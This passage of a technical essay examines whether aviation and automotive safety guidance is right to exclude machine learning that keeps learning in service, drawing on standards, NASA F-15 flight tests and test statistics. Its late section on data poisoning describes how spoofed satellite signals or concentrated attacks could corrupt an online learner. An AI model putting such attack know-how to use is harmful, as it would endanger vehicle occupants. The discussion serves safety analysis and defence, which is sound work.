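The same annex comes closest to online learning when it discusses dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. TR 5469 gives the example of a robot whose weights change through its own individual learning, and contrasts this with regular updates managed by people. It does not explain how to assure such a robot, but notes that the part of IEC 61508 on dynamic reconfiguration is under review for future editions, as is the entry on using AI to correct faults. A revised IEC 61508 could therefore affect online learning more than TR 5469 does.

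### Failure analysis for offline training

Clause 11.5.3 recommends process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA), in which engineers go through a process step by step and work out what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The SAE and EUROCAE committee took a similar approach when it derived its objectives. The clause is headed "PFMEA for offline training of AI technology" and applies the method to bias and other weaknesses introduced before deployment.

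TR 5469 has no equivalent clause for online learning. It lists the learning process among the things engineers should consider when they model faults, but does not treat learning in service separately. It also suggests checking for new objects and shifts in the data at runtime. These checks could detect that the warehouse robot's surroundings have changed, but not that its last update has made it worse.

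PFMEA could probably be adapted to analyse how the robot selects images, labels them, calculates new weights and decides whether to use them. For the labelling step, engineers might find that a dirty lens makes distances look too long, so that the robot labels images wrongly and then trains on those labels. Catching the problem in service would be harder than analysing it, because the robot itself, or a conventional system supervising it, would have to recognise it in time.

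### TS 22440 and the move to requirements

TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence*), will have more force. ISO and IEC originally planned it as a single document with both requirements and guidance. On 6 May 2024, they closed that project and registered Part 1 of a series. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

TR 5469 "describes" risk factors, methods and processes, whereas the new document "provides requirements" on them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. The requirements also cover terminology, techniques and system architectures, and the document extends to AI that developers use to verify safety functions. Companies are to apply it together with the functional safety standards for their field. According to BSI, the reason for the project is that existing cross-industry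 safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for companies to adopt.

The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists that part under the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, so the people who maintain that standard are involved in its successor for AI. It is unconfirmed whether ISO and IEC have since published any of the three parts.

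The published scopes do not mention learning in service. According to BSI's description, the series applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise specified, which leaves open whether a system may learn in service. The committee could turn the table's notes into a requirement, set conditions for learning at levels A to C, or leave the subject out. If the notes became a requirement, a manufacturer could no longer claim conformity for a protective stop that keeps learning, but could still claim it for a learning system properly separated from every safety function.

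## Which changes in service count as online learning

A car that estimates how heavily it is loaded, a cruise control that adapts to its driver and a maintenance assistant that keeps notes all behave differently after a month of use. Whether any of them counts as an online learner depends partly on which document is applied. EASA requires a model frozen at approval, the SAE and EUROCAE draft covers only non-adaptive machine learning, and ISO and IEC define continuous learning as training during operation. A neural network that changes its weights in flight clearly counts as an online learner under all three. The classification is less clear for a system with fixed weights and a growing memory, or for a simple calibration that engineers could test completely before approval.

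Four questions help compare such systems: what changes, what causes the change, whether engineers fixed and examined the possible behaviours beforehand, and whether two identical units can come to behave differently. EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee write only for aviation, but their terms can serve as tests for cars too.

### A state estimator

Suppose a car uses a neural network with fixed weights to predict its stopping distance, and one of the network's inputs is the mass of the car. The car cannot weigh itself, so a small conventional program estimates the mass m from the driving force F and the acceleration a. Ignoring drag and slopes, each new measurement moves the estimate by a fraction k of the difference:

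m ← m + k(F/a − m)

This update has the same form as a training step. Gradient descent on the loss L = ½(F/a − m)², with a learning rate of k, gives exactly the same update to m. Mathematically, the program learns one parameter from operational data.

Few engineers would call updating an estimate of a car's mass machine learning, and it is easy to assure. Only one number changes, it has a physical meaning, and engineers can test the network over the whole range of possible masses. Two cars with different loads will hold different estimates, but the difference does not last. If k, the weight given to each new measurement, is 0.1, an old estimate has only 0.5% of its original influence after 50 measurements.

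The estimated mass is an input to the network, so the network itself is still frozen and non-adaptive. This is an interpretation, since the restrictions do not mention estimators. EASA's broad definition of AI includes statistical approaches, but Issue 02 of its concept paper applies only to machine learning, so the estimator probably falls outside the paper's scope.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in the FAA-sponsored study *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, set a different boundary. They called a system adaptive if it uses active feedback to refine its parameters towards a goal, which would include the mass estimator. They saw little danger in estimating a parameter to improve efficiency, provided the estimate stays within a safe range and the system has a fallback. They were more cautious about a controller that calculates its own settings from the estimate, because even an error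 within the permitted range could make the controller less robust.

Suppose the engineers instead build a correction into the network. Its last layer adds a number b to the predicted stopping distance, and the car adjusts b slightly after each stop. The model is not frozen, however narrow the range of b, because one of the network's parameters changes in service. If the engineers stored b in a separate program that ran after the network, the car would behave identically, but the network would be frozen. A rule that requires fixed parameters can therefore exclude a harmless calibration just because the adjusted number is stored inside the network.

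### A function that adapts to one driver

An automatic gearbox might learn that its driver likes to change up late, and a cruise control might learn how closely its driver likes to follow other cars. Suppose a cruise control starts with a gap of 2 seconds and changes it by 0.05 seconds whenever the driver overrides it, staying between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. It has only 21 possible settings, so engineers can test them all before approval. Two cars with different drivers will develop lasting differences, but neither can reach an untested setting.

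This cruise control stores a preference and trains no model, so it is best read as frozen, non-adaptive and free of continuous learning, though this is again an interpretation. Wilkinson and colleagues would probably call it adaptive, since they count even a rule-based system as adaptive if it uses feedback from the user to refine the weights of its rules.

By contrast, training a neural network in the car on its driver's own braking counts as online learning under the wording of all three terms. The driver's behaviour determines how the weights change, and nobody can have examined every network that might result. A driver who habitually brakes late could train the car to brake late too, even when someone else borrows it.

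Training only at night, while the car is parked, would not change whether the system counts as online learning, as with the runway camera that learns in the hangar. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system that adapts periodically "partially adaptive" and one that adapts continuously "fully adaptive".

### NASA's adaptive flight controller

NASA has flown a true online learner on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the project began with a frozen, pretrained network, flown in 1999 and 2002, that supplied aerodynamic data to the flight controller much like a look-up table. The original team had mistakenly trained this network on data for square engine nozzles instead of the aircraft's round ones, and the aircraft handled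 worse in pitch as a result.

NASA left the mistake in place to see whether a learning system would detect it. During flights in 2003, an algorithm estimated the aerodynamic values in real time and a second network learned the corrections. The largest correction, more than 50%, was to the effect of angle of attack on pitching moment. The aircraft recorded these corrections but did not pass them to the controller. When engineers applied them in a simulation, the predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of three levels.

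In 2006, NASA let neural networks change the control of the aircraft in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, described a conventional controller that tried to make the F-15 respond like a reference model with good handling. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections whenever the real response differed too much from the model. Leaving out a damping term, the learning rule changed each weight W by

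ΔW = −G · e · B · Δt

Here e is the controller's error signal, B is the weight's input, and G sets how fast the weight adapts. The time step Δt was 0.0125 seconds, so the weights could change 80 times a second. The engineers limited the size of the weights and added a dead zone, a threshold below which errors caused no learning.

The NASA project aimed to help a pilot land a damaged aircraft. NASA simulated damage by locking the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, and by altering the movement of the canards to make the aircraft less stable. Two pilots then flew in formation and tracked another aircraft through a 3g turn. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The project sought to improve handling by one full level.

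The results were mixed. With the stabilator locked in its normal position for steady flight, pilot A's rating for getting onto the target in the turn improved from 5 to 3 when the networks were learning. With the stabilator locked two degrees away from that position, pilot B's rating for the same task in pitch worsened from 2 to 5 when they were learning. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the networks somewhat reduced the unwanted link between pitch and roll, but made the aircraft much more prone to pilot-induced oscillation in pitch, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. With no simulated damage, the learning did not make the handling worse.

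The ratings are hard to interpret because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A rated the formation task a 6 when first flying with a locked stabilator and no help from the networks, then a 3 with the same failure on a later flight. The conventional controller also handled the failures well, which left less for the networks to improve.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* why pilot B also experienced a sideways oscillation in formation flight. NASA had locked the stabilator in three positions, but for small movements the aircraft responded in essentially the same way in all three. A fixed controller would therefore have behaved much the same each time, but the learned weights differed from flight to flight. On two of pilot B's flights they produced an abnormal roll response, and pilot B rated the sideways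 handling 7 on both.

Most of the problem came from a single weight that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch commands. This weight had reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it distorted the roll. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion, but the network did not learn it because the roll errors never left the dead zone. The engineers had set the dead zone to stop the system reacting to trivial errors, and a narrower one might have made it too sensitive.

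One aircraft ended up with noticeably different controllers after short flights with different pilots and nearly the same fault, which suggests that identical units could diverge quickly. The flights also show that limiting the weights does not mean every combination within the limits has been examined.

The tests with reduced stability went better. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In one of the more severe tests, learning raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees.

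However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test in which the stick moves back and forth at increasing speed. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warned that this could eventually set off vibrations in the structure. The networks had no measurement of the stability margin, so they could improve what they measured while making the aircraft less safe in another respect.

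Bomben and colleagues also reported that the system needed a great deal of tuning, which contradicts the promise that it would cope with unforeseen failures. NASA later improved the design and compared several versions, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues described in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. It follows from the text that the 2006 controller learned continuously and was neither frozen nor non-adaptive.

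### What the FAA-sponsored study concluded

Wilkinson and colleagues examined how to certify a controller of this kind for civil aircraft. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed adaptive systems, and Honeywell then compared an example flight controller with the objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. The example controller calculates new parameters in flight and starts using them when the pilot or a fault detector triggers it.

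Three of the study's engineers, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, had already pointed out in *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2013) that the testing methods in DO-178C assume software that does not adapt. A test compares an output with the expected one, but the right output of an adaptive controller depends on what it has learned, which the tester may not know. Even one parameter confined to a narrow range can take infinitely many values, so engineers cannot test them all.

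The 2016 study therefore proposed relying less on testing and more on mathematical proof. Before writing the software, engineers would specify properties that the whole system must have. For the example controller these included:

- The adaptation is stable and settles on a solution.
- The adaptive part takes control only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off does not jolt the aircraft.
- It does not learn from noise, or drift away from a good solution when there is nothing useful to learn.

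Wilkinson and colleagues thought this approach would need "no major change" to the regulatory framework, but EASA later expected online learning to require large changes, according to its roadmaps. The two positions are not hard to reconcile, because the study considered a controller with a known physical model and a limited set of parameters. A network that finds runways in images, by contrast, has millions of weights, and no equation describes what a runway looks like.

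The study is not FAA policy, and even for the controller it showed a possible route without completing it. Engineers still had no way to group the learned states into a manageable number of classes or to measure how many of those states they had checked. Honeywell's analysis of the DO-178C objectives was unfinished, and the team recommended a demonstration on a real system.

Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, formally verified one method of adaptive control under stated assumptions. This is some evidence that engineers can sometimes use proof to examine an adaptive system's behaviour in advance without testing every set of parameters.

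### Fixed weights with a changing memory

A recurrent network carries information from one moment to the next. Its memory h and its output y depend on the current input x, the earlier memory and the fixed weights θ:

h ← g(h, x; θ)

y = f(h, x; θ)

A pedestrian detector might use such a memory to keep track of someone who walks behind a parked van. If the memory covers only the last two seconds, two cars that receive the same input during those two seconds will produce the same output, whatever happened before. Engineers can therefore test the detector on short video sequences, much as they would test an ordinary network on single images.

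A longer memory is harder to assess. A maintenance assistant built on a language model with fixed weights might store mechanics' notes and use them to answer later questions. If a mechanic wrongly records that a certain vibration is harmless, the assistant may repeat the mistake for months. Copies in two hangars will gradually give different advice despite having identical weights, and nobody could have examined every collection of notes in advance.

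EASA's distinction depends on the model's parameters, so the assistant counts as frozen under EASA's wording. It probably does not learn continuously in the ISO and IEC sense either, because nothing trains the model. It is doubtful whether the assistant is non-adaptive, because EUROCAE describes an online system as one that continues "to learn and adapt its operation", without mentioning parameters. That description could include an assistant that learns from its notes.

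Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA's guidance, define a static model as one whose parameter values and architecture do not change in service. The assistant's language model would qualify. But the report concentrates on feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, so it has little reason to consider memory. (It also uses "online learning" for training that presents examples one at a time. In that sense, engineers could use online learning in the laboratory to produce a model that is frozen in service.)

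The boundary between parameters and memory is partly a matter of labelling. A designer could store the weights of a runway detector in h and use a fixed program to update them:

h ← h − η∇L(h)

y = f(x; h)

The designer could then say that the only parameters are the learning rate η and the program's settings, which never change. Yet the system would learn in exactly the same way as a camera that corrects its own weights after each landing. An authority would probably reject this description, but a rule that mentions only fixed parameters does not clearly exclude the system. The FAA's term "learned AI", for implementations that are static in the operating environment, might exclude it more easily.

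### Switching among approved models

Suppose a runway camera holds four frozen models, for day, night, snow and heavy rain, and uses the time and a weather sensor to choose between them. The active weights change whenever it switches, but engineers can test all four models and all 12 possible switches. Two cameras in the same conditions will use the same model, whatever their history.

Conventional flight controllers do something similar when they look up their settings in a table by speed and altitude, a technique called gain scheduling. Wilkinson and colleagues treat this as non-adaptive because the system selects from values that engineers have prepared. They left it out of their detailed study because ordinary DO-178C methods can verify it. The switching camera is also best classified as non-adaptive, and as frozen, since EASA allows an ML constituent to contain more than one model.

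If the camera instead kept a score for each model and increasingly favoured the one that had recently done best, this would probably count as online learning under all three terms, even though every model it can choose has passed its tests. Each model would still be frozen, but the selector would be learning. After a winter in Norway, it might keep using the snow model for too long on a flight to Spain, while a camera from another aircraft chose correctly.

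### Recording data for training elsewhere

A vehicle that only records data is the easiest case, since EUROCAE's scope note expressly allows recording. Two such vehicles will store different recordings but still behave identically. They are frozen and non-adaptive, and they do not learn continuously, even if the manufacturer uses the recordings for training elsewhere.

NASA's 2003 flights fall between recording and learning. A network learned on the aircraft, rather than in the separate environment EUROCAE describes, but its results could not reach the controller and so could not affect the flight. If the purpose is to keep untested behaviour out of service, this arrangement is as safe as recording, provided the network is reliably separated from the controller.

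The table gives the verdicts, with "text" for those that follow from the wording and "reading" for those that depend on interpretation.

| System | Frozen? | Non-adaptive? | Continuous learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass estimator beside a fixed network | Yes (reading) | Yes (reading) | No (reading) |
| Network that recalibrates one of its own parameters | No (text) | No (text) | Yes (text) |
| Cruise control that stores a preferred gap | Yes (reading) | Yes (reading) | No (reading) |
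| Network that trains on one driver's braking | No (text) | No (text) | Yes (text) |
| NASA's F-15 controller of 2006 | No (text) | No (text) | Yes (text) |
| Pedestrian detector with a two-second memory | Yes (text) | Yes (reading) | No (reading) |
| Language model with fixed weights and lasting notes | Yes (text) | Doubtful (reading) | Probably not (reading) |
| Camera that switches models by a fixed rule | Yes (reading) | Yes (reading) | No (reading) |
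| Camera that learns which model to prefer | No (reading) | No (reading) | Yes (reading) |
| Vehicle that only records data | Yes (text) | Yes (text) | No (text) |

### A reading that fits the purpose

The restrictions exist mainly so that the evidence an authority approved still describes the system in service. The reading that best fits this purpose would treat a system as frozen if engineers had fixed and examined every state that operation could bring it into. "State" here means everything the system stores that affects its output, including weights, calibration values and memory. If S is the set of states the system can reach and A is the set that the evidence covers, the condition is

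S ⊆ A

S contains only the approved weights for an ordinary frozen network without memory, and 21 settings for the cruise control. The mass estimator and the recalibrating network could both meet the condition, because engineers can cover a narrow range of one number by testing and analysis. The maintenance assistant would not meet it, even though its weights are fixed. The F-15 controller would also fail, because its limits allowed combinations of weights that nobody had examined.

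This reading goes beyond what the documents say. EASA limits its guidance to a frozen model, and a manufacturer with a self-calibrating network could not expect the agency to ignore that wording. The literal rule is also much easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare the weights in an aircraft with the approved file in minutes. Under the broader reading, a manufacturer and an authority could argue for months about whether the evidence covers a range of states. A company might also claim that it had examined a range when it had only set limits, and the F-15 flights show that a controller can misbehave within its limits.

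Engineers can treat memory as just another input if they can test a representative sample of it. No one can test a frozen network on every possible image, so it seems unfair to demand that engineers examine every possible memory. For the pedestrian detector, a representative sample of short sequences should be enough. But the maintenance assistant's notes accumulate over months and may include its own earlier mistakes, so engineers can hardly collect a representative sample of such histories before the system enters service.

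A workable compromise would be to keep fixed parameters as the normal test, but also check whether any lasting memory can change the system's behaviour and whether any changing parameter stays within a range that engineers have fully examined. For systems that adapt only during development, Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that developers show that the update mechanism is disabled, so that the system cannot accidentally start adapting in service.

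## Whether the reasons given justify excluding online learning

The reasons given for excluding online learning justify leaving large neural networks that learn in service out of the guidance for now, but they do not justify a permanent ban. Several of them better support restricting online learning than excluding it, by limiting what a system may learn and when it may use the result, and by specifying what it must record. The case for exclusion is weakest for small adjustments within tested limits and for emergencies that no frozen model was trained to handle.

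### The argument in five premises

EASA, the FAA and the standards bodies give their reasons in a few scattered sentences. Together these suggest an argument with five premises. In the table, "reconstructed" marks a premise that is necessary for the argument but unstated.

| Premise | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An authority approves one identified configuration of a system | Stated, but not as a reason for the exclusion |
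| Evidence | The safety evidence describes that configuration | Stated |
| Change | Online learning alters the configuration after approval | Stated, and true by definition |
| Method | No accepted method can assure those alterations in advance | Partly reconstructed |
| Coverage | Guidance should cover only what accepted methods can assure | Reconstructed |

The conclusion is that guidance should not cover online learning yet.

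SAE International and EUROCAE rely on the configuration premise when they say that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA also listed configuration control among the evidence it expects for AI. ISO and IEC state the evidence premise in TR 5469, where they warn that as a model keeps improving, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

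In its 2020 roadmap, EASA called learning in operation incompatible with current certification processes. This claim is close to the method premise but weaker, because a sound method might exist that current processes don't accommodate. The FAA came closer to the premise when it wrote that nobody can qualify every version of a changing model and that assurance must therefore address the learning itself.

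Without the coverage premise, the reasons given do not justify excluding online learning. EASA could publish objectives for online learning and let applicants propose methods. EUROCAE gives only an order of work, in which the standard comes first.

Even if all five premises are true, they support only postponing online learning, because the premise about methods may stop being true. A permanent ban would require the stronger claim that no method could ever work, which neither EASA nor the FAA makes in its roadmaps.

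### What counts as the approved configuration

The best objection to the configuration premise is that one configuration could cover many sets of weights. An authority could approve a runway camera's starting weights together with its learning algorithm, limits on how much the weights may change, and tests that new weights must pass. An update that stayed within those limits and passed those tests would leave the approved configuration unchanged, just as a cruise control stays the same product when it switches between 21 tested settings.

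Regulators outside aviation have accepted a version of this idea. The EU's AI Act allows for changes that the provider determined in advance. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration allows pre-planned model updates if the developer can show beforehand that they are safe (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Safe Model Updates*).

The configuration premise therefore supports restricting learning to approved limits. But even if the configuration is redefined, the manufacturer would still have to show that every set of weights within those limits is acceptable, or that the tests will detect any that are not.

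### Testing one model and testing 73,000

Suppose engineers test a frozen runway detector on 3,000 independent images that represent the conditions of service, and see no dangerous failure. If the detector's true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for the weights they tested.

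Suppose 200 aircraft each update their detector once a day. They produce 200 × 365 = 73,000 models a year. Testing each model on 3,000 cases would not be enough, because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all of them. If all 73,000 models were that bad, about 3,600 would pass.

A simple rule called the union bound deals with this. The chance that at least one bad model passes is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. To keep it below 5% over the whole year, the number of test cases n must satisfy

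73,000 × 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≈ 14,200. This is fewer than five times as many cases for 73,000 times as many models, because a bad model's chance of passing falls exponentially with the number of tests. Doubling the fleet would add only about 700 cases. All the models can share one set of cases, provided that the set never influences the updates.

Collecting enough cases is thus a smaller obstacle than it may seem. However, every model must pass all 14,200 cases before an aircraft uses it, which requires about a billion test runs a year. Whether that is practical depends on how long each test takes. A computer that processes ten images a second could check a new detector in 24 minutes, while the aircraft is parked. If each case were a three-minute simulated approach, one computer running in real time would need 30 days to check a single day's update. A controller that changes its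 weights in flight, as the one on NASA's F-15 did, leaves no time to test the new weights before using them.

The test would also reject many good models. A detector that failed once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, would have only a 24% chance of passing all 14,200. Engineers could use a larger test set and allow a few failures, but this would take even longer. Many functions also need a failure rate far below 0.1%, and a limit of one in 100,000 would require about 100 times as many cases.

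### Keeping the test representative and independent

The best reason for learning in service is that conditions change, but those changes also make a stored test set go out of date. Suppose airports install a new type of runway light. The stored images still show the old lights, so a detector could pass the test while performing badly at the refitted airports. To keep the test set representative, engineers would have to collect and label new cases about as fast as conditions change. They would then have much of the data needed to retrain a frozen model.

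It is also difficult to keep test results from influencing later updates. If a failed update sends the camera back to the previous day's weights, the next update starts from a different place than it would have after a pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe the possible histories as a branching tree. Even if each test reveals only a pass or a fail, T tests can lead to 2ᵀ − 1 different models. If the 200 aircraft learn separately for a year, covering every branch requires

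200 × (2³⁶⁵ − 1) × 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

or about 261,000 cases, 18 times as many as before.

A designer could avoid this by letting the algorithm continue learning from its latest weights whether or not they passed the test, and using the test only to choose which weights the aircraft uses. This works if the weights in use do not affect the data the aircraft collects, which is roughly true for a camera system that has no influence on the flight path but not for a controller that steers the aircraft.

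Feng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Food and Drug Administration, simulated what happens without such precautions. In the simulation, a developer proposed 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible, tested each on the same 100 cases, and used the results to look for changes that happened to suit those cases. With no correction for the repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of the runs. By the end, it indicated that performance had risen by at least 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but performance had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

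Suitable corrections kept the risk of approving a worse model to the intended 10%, but they can also block good updates. In a second simulation, where most changes were improvements, the standard correction approved an average of two updates in up to 15 tests. The best alternative approved 5.5, partly because the developer had to specify an updating plan in advance. Engineers from EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean also warn about repeated testing in aviation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows engineers to evaluate several models on one test set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees about performance on new data may not hold.

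The evidence premise is therefore a strong reason to postpone guidance on systems that change too quickly for anyone to test. For a system that updates overnight and can be tested in minutes, the premise supports only the restriction that new weights must pass a controlled and current test before use.

### Assuring the learning procedure

If assurance addressed the learning itself, as the FAA suggests, engineers could avoid testing every model in service. They would test the learning procedure before approval by running it through many simulated years of operation and checking the models it produces.

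The earlier calculation also works with simulated years instead of images. If 3,000 independent and representative years produced no unacceptable model, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such years would produce one. For a fleet of 200 aircraft, that is at most one aircraft with an unacceptable model every five years on average.

Such a test would take an enormous amount of computing. 3,000 years of daily updates would produce about 1.1 million models. By the union bound, each would need about 16,900 test cases, or 18.5 billion runs in total. The two 5% risks of error add up, so the combined confidence would be about 90%. But the engineers could do all this on the ground before approval, on as many computers as they could afford, so no aircraft would have to wait for a result.

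The greater difficulty is making the simulated years representative. Engineers can collect test images from real flights, but they have no data from future years, so each simulated year would need a plausible sequence of weather, airports, sensor faults and wrong labels. An operational design domain normally describes the conditions in which a model must work, and EASA uses it as the framework for selecting training data and monitoring data in operation. To assure a learning procedure, engineers would also have to state how quickly those conditions may change and in what order.

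Aircraft in the same fleet also encounter many of the same conditions. If a new type of runway light causes errors in one aircraft's camera system, it may cause them in most of the others in the same month. An average of one bad model every five years could then mean none for decades, followed by dozens at once.

Assuring the learning procedure is probably the right long-term answer to the method premise, but engineers have not agreed how to choose which input histories to simulate. Until they do, this is a reason to postpone online learning for any system whose future inputs are as varied as camera images. It is a much weaker reason for a system that adjusts one number within a tested range, because the number stays in that range whatever inputs the system receives.

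### Loss of earlier skills

A network stores many skills in the same weights, so adjusting them to fit only recent examples can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If an aircraft's network kept learning during six months at a desert base, it might lose its ability to recognise wet runways, even if they were common in the original training data. Forgetting is therefore a wider problem than the neglect of rare cases described in TR 5469.

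Engineers can reduce catastrophic forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or letting the network change only some of its weights. These methods often help, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that they give no guarantee, so the developer still has to retest the updated model.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose calculating in advance how far the weights may move. They look for a region T around the approved weights in which every possible set of weights θ′ still meets the original requirement:

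E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures the model's error on an input x with the correct answer y, E is the average over the conditions of the original task, and δ is the largest average error allowed. If an update would leave the region, the system moves it back inside, whatever data the system is learning from.

For example, suppose a detector has only two weights and reports a runway when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0.8, and a certain image gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. If w₁ may vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and w₂ from 0.1 to 0.5, the lowest possible score is 0.9, so every permitted pair of weights detects this runway. If the learning algorithm proposes w₁ = 0.7, the system reduces it to 0.6.

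For a larger network, the method passes such ranges through one layer after another, which takes at most about four times as much computing as running the network normally. An optimisation algorithm then searches for the largest region that still meets the requirement, because a larger region leaves more room to learn.

This could greatly reduce the testing problem. Suppose engineers fixed the region, then took 3,000 fresh and representative cases and proved that no weights in the region failed on any of them. They could then say with 95% confidence that every model in the region had a failure rate below 0.1%, however many models the fleet produced. This would take about as much computing as 12,000 ordinary test runs, instead of a billion.

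### How far the proofs reach

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far. It performed about as well as networks trained with the usual methods for reducing forgetting, and it had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With a large store of old examples, it did better than an established method that also stores examples. For colour photographs, they used a larger network but trained only its last layer after the first task.

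Training only the last layer avoids one of the method's main weaknesses. In deep networks, the calculated ranges become much wider than the real ones, which can leave the early layers almost no room to change. A runway camera with only its last layer trained could reweight the shapes it already detects, but it could hardly learn to detect new ones.

The guarantee also covers only the original task. It does not show that the model has learned the new task correctly, and no method could guarantee that for arbitrary new data. If the runway lights changed, the camera would keep its proven performance with the old lights but might perform badly with the new ones.

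*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same technique to reinforcement learning. Starting from a controller that is safe in one task, the method collects examples of safe behaviour, calculates a region of weights that provably satisfies the safety requirement, and clips every later update so that the weights stay inside that region. Here too, the proof applies to the original task, so a region calculated for steering on dry runways would not show that the controller is safe on icy ones.

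These results weaken the method premise without refuting it. They show that engineers can sometimes prove limits on learning that hold for any future data, which goes well beyond capping the size of the weights, as NASA did on the F-15. But no aviation authority is known to have accepted such a proof. Forgetting is a reason for postponing online learning in large networks, but in small ones, restricting learning to a proven region would probably be enough.

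### Whether guidance has to wait for a complete method

The coverage premise is open to a different objection, because there is no complete certification method for frozen models either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for safety-critical machine learning, which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and architectural restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. Even so, developers have shown that some machine learning systems, including one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C.

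EASA responded to the gaps for frozen models by capping the assurance level, so its guidance still covers less critical applications. It could do the same for online learning, with a lower cap. That might help produce the experience that authorities say they lack, whereas excluding online learning gives manufacturers little reason to gather it.

The best reply is that the two gaps differ in kind. Engineers who test a frozen model may not know how well it will perform on rare inputs, but they are testing the model that will fly, which is not true of a large network that keeps learning. A low cap would limit the harm from a failure, but applicants would still not know what evidence to provide.

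This argument is convincing for a runway-camera network with millions of changing weights, but much less so for a network that recalibrates one parameter within a narrow range. It therefore doesn't justify excluding all online learning.

### Missing and wrong labels

Many systems get no feedback in service on whether their outputs were correct. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement in time, nothing happens and the car records no error to learn from. The errors it does record are a biased sample that omits some of the most dangerous ones.

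A system can obtain labels automatically from another sensor, but these may be wrong. Suppose the runway camera compares its estimates with the satellite position after each landing. If the satellite error is random, with a typical size σ of 2 metres, it largely averages out over N landings:

σ/√N = 2/√400 = 0.1 metres

But if technicians have entered the aircraft's antenna position with a 2-metre error, every label is wrong in the same direction, and after 400 landings the camera has learned the error. The camera would even appear to have improved if tested against the same satellite position.

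Wrong labels also affect offline learning. EASA warned in 2020 that incomplete or incorrect data could influence a model's behaviour. But with offline learning, engineers can inspect the data and the trained model before anyone relies on it.

Some functions routinely receive good labels. For example, a car that predicts its stopping distance can measure the actual distance a few seconds later. Poor labels are therefore a reason to restrict online learning to functions with a reliable and independent source of correct answers, but not to exclude it altogether.

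### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can also deliberately supply wrong data, which is known as data poisoning. In 2020, EASA listed data poisoning among the new vulnerabilities that would need specific controls. A frozen model may have been poisoned during development, but an online learner remains exposed throughout its service life, and much of its training data comes from places the manufacturer does not control.

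Someone who broadcast false satellite signals near an airport could mislead any aircraft that relied on them. A camera system with a frozen model would be unaffected once the signals stopped, but one that had learned online, using the false positions as labels, would still have the error at the next airport.

The proven region of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues helps here because it remains valid whatever data the system receives, including data chosen by an attacker. But it limits only the average error, so an attacker could concentrate errors in one place or condition. Suppose the requirement allows failures on 0.1% of landings, and 0.05% of landings take place at one small airport. The attacker could make the camera fail on every landing there without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, engineers would need separate requirements for each airport, or for each condition an attacker might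 target.

Poisoning is a good reason to postpone guidance on online learning until it can also cover security, which the SAE and EUROCAE committee has left to a separate report. Once such guidance exists, it should restrict online learning to authenticated or cross-checked data.

### Aircraft that grow apart

If 200 aircraft carry the same frozen model, experience with one is evidence about all the others. Suppose each makes 1,000 landings in a year and none has a dangerous failure. With 200,000 landings on the same weights, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0015% per landing, assuming the landings are independent and typical. If each aircraft updates its own model every day, each set of weights is used for only two or three landings, so its own record provides almost no evidence about its failure rate.

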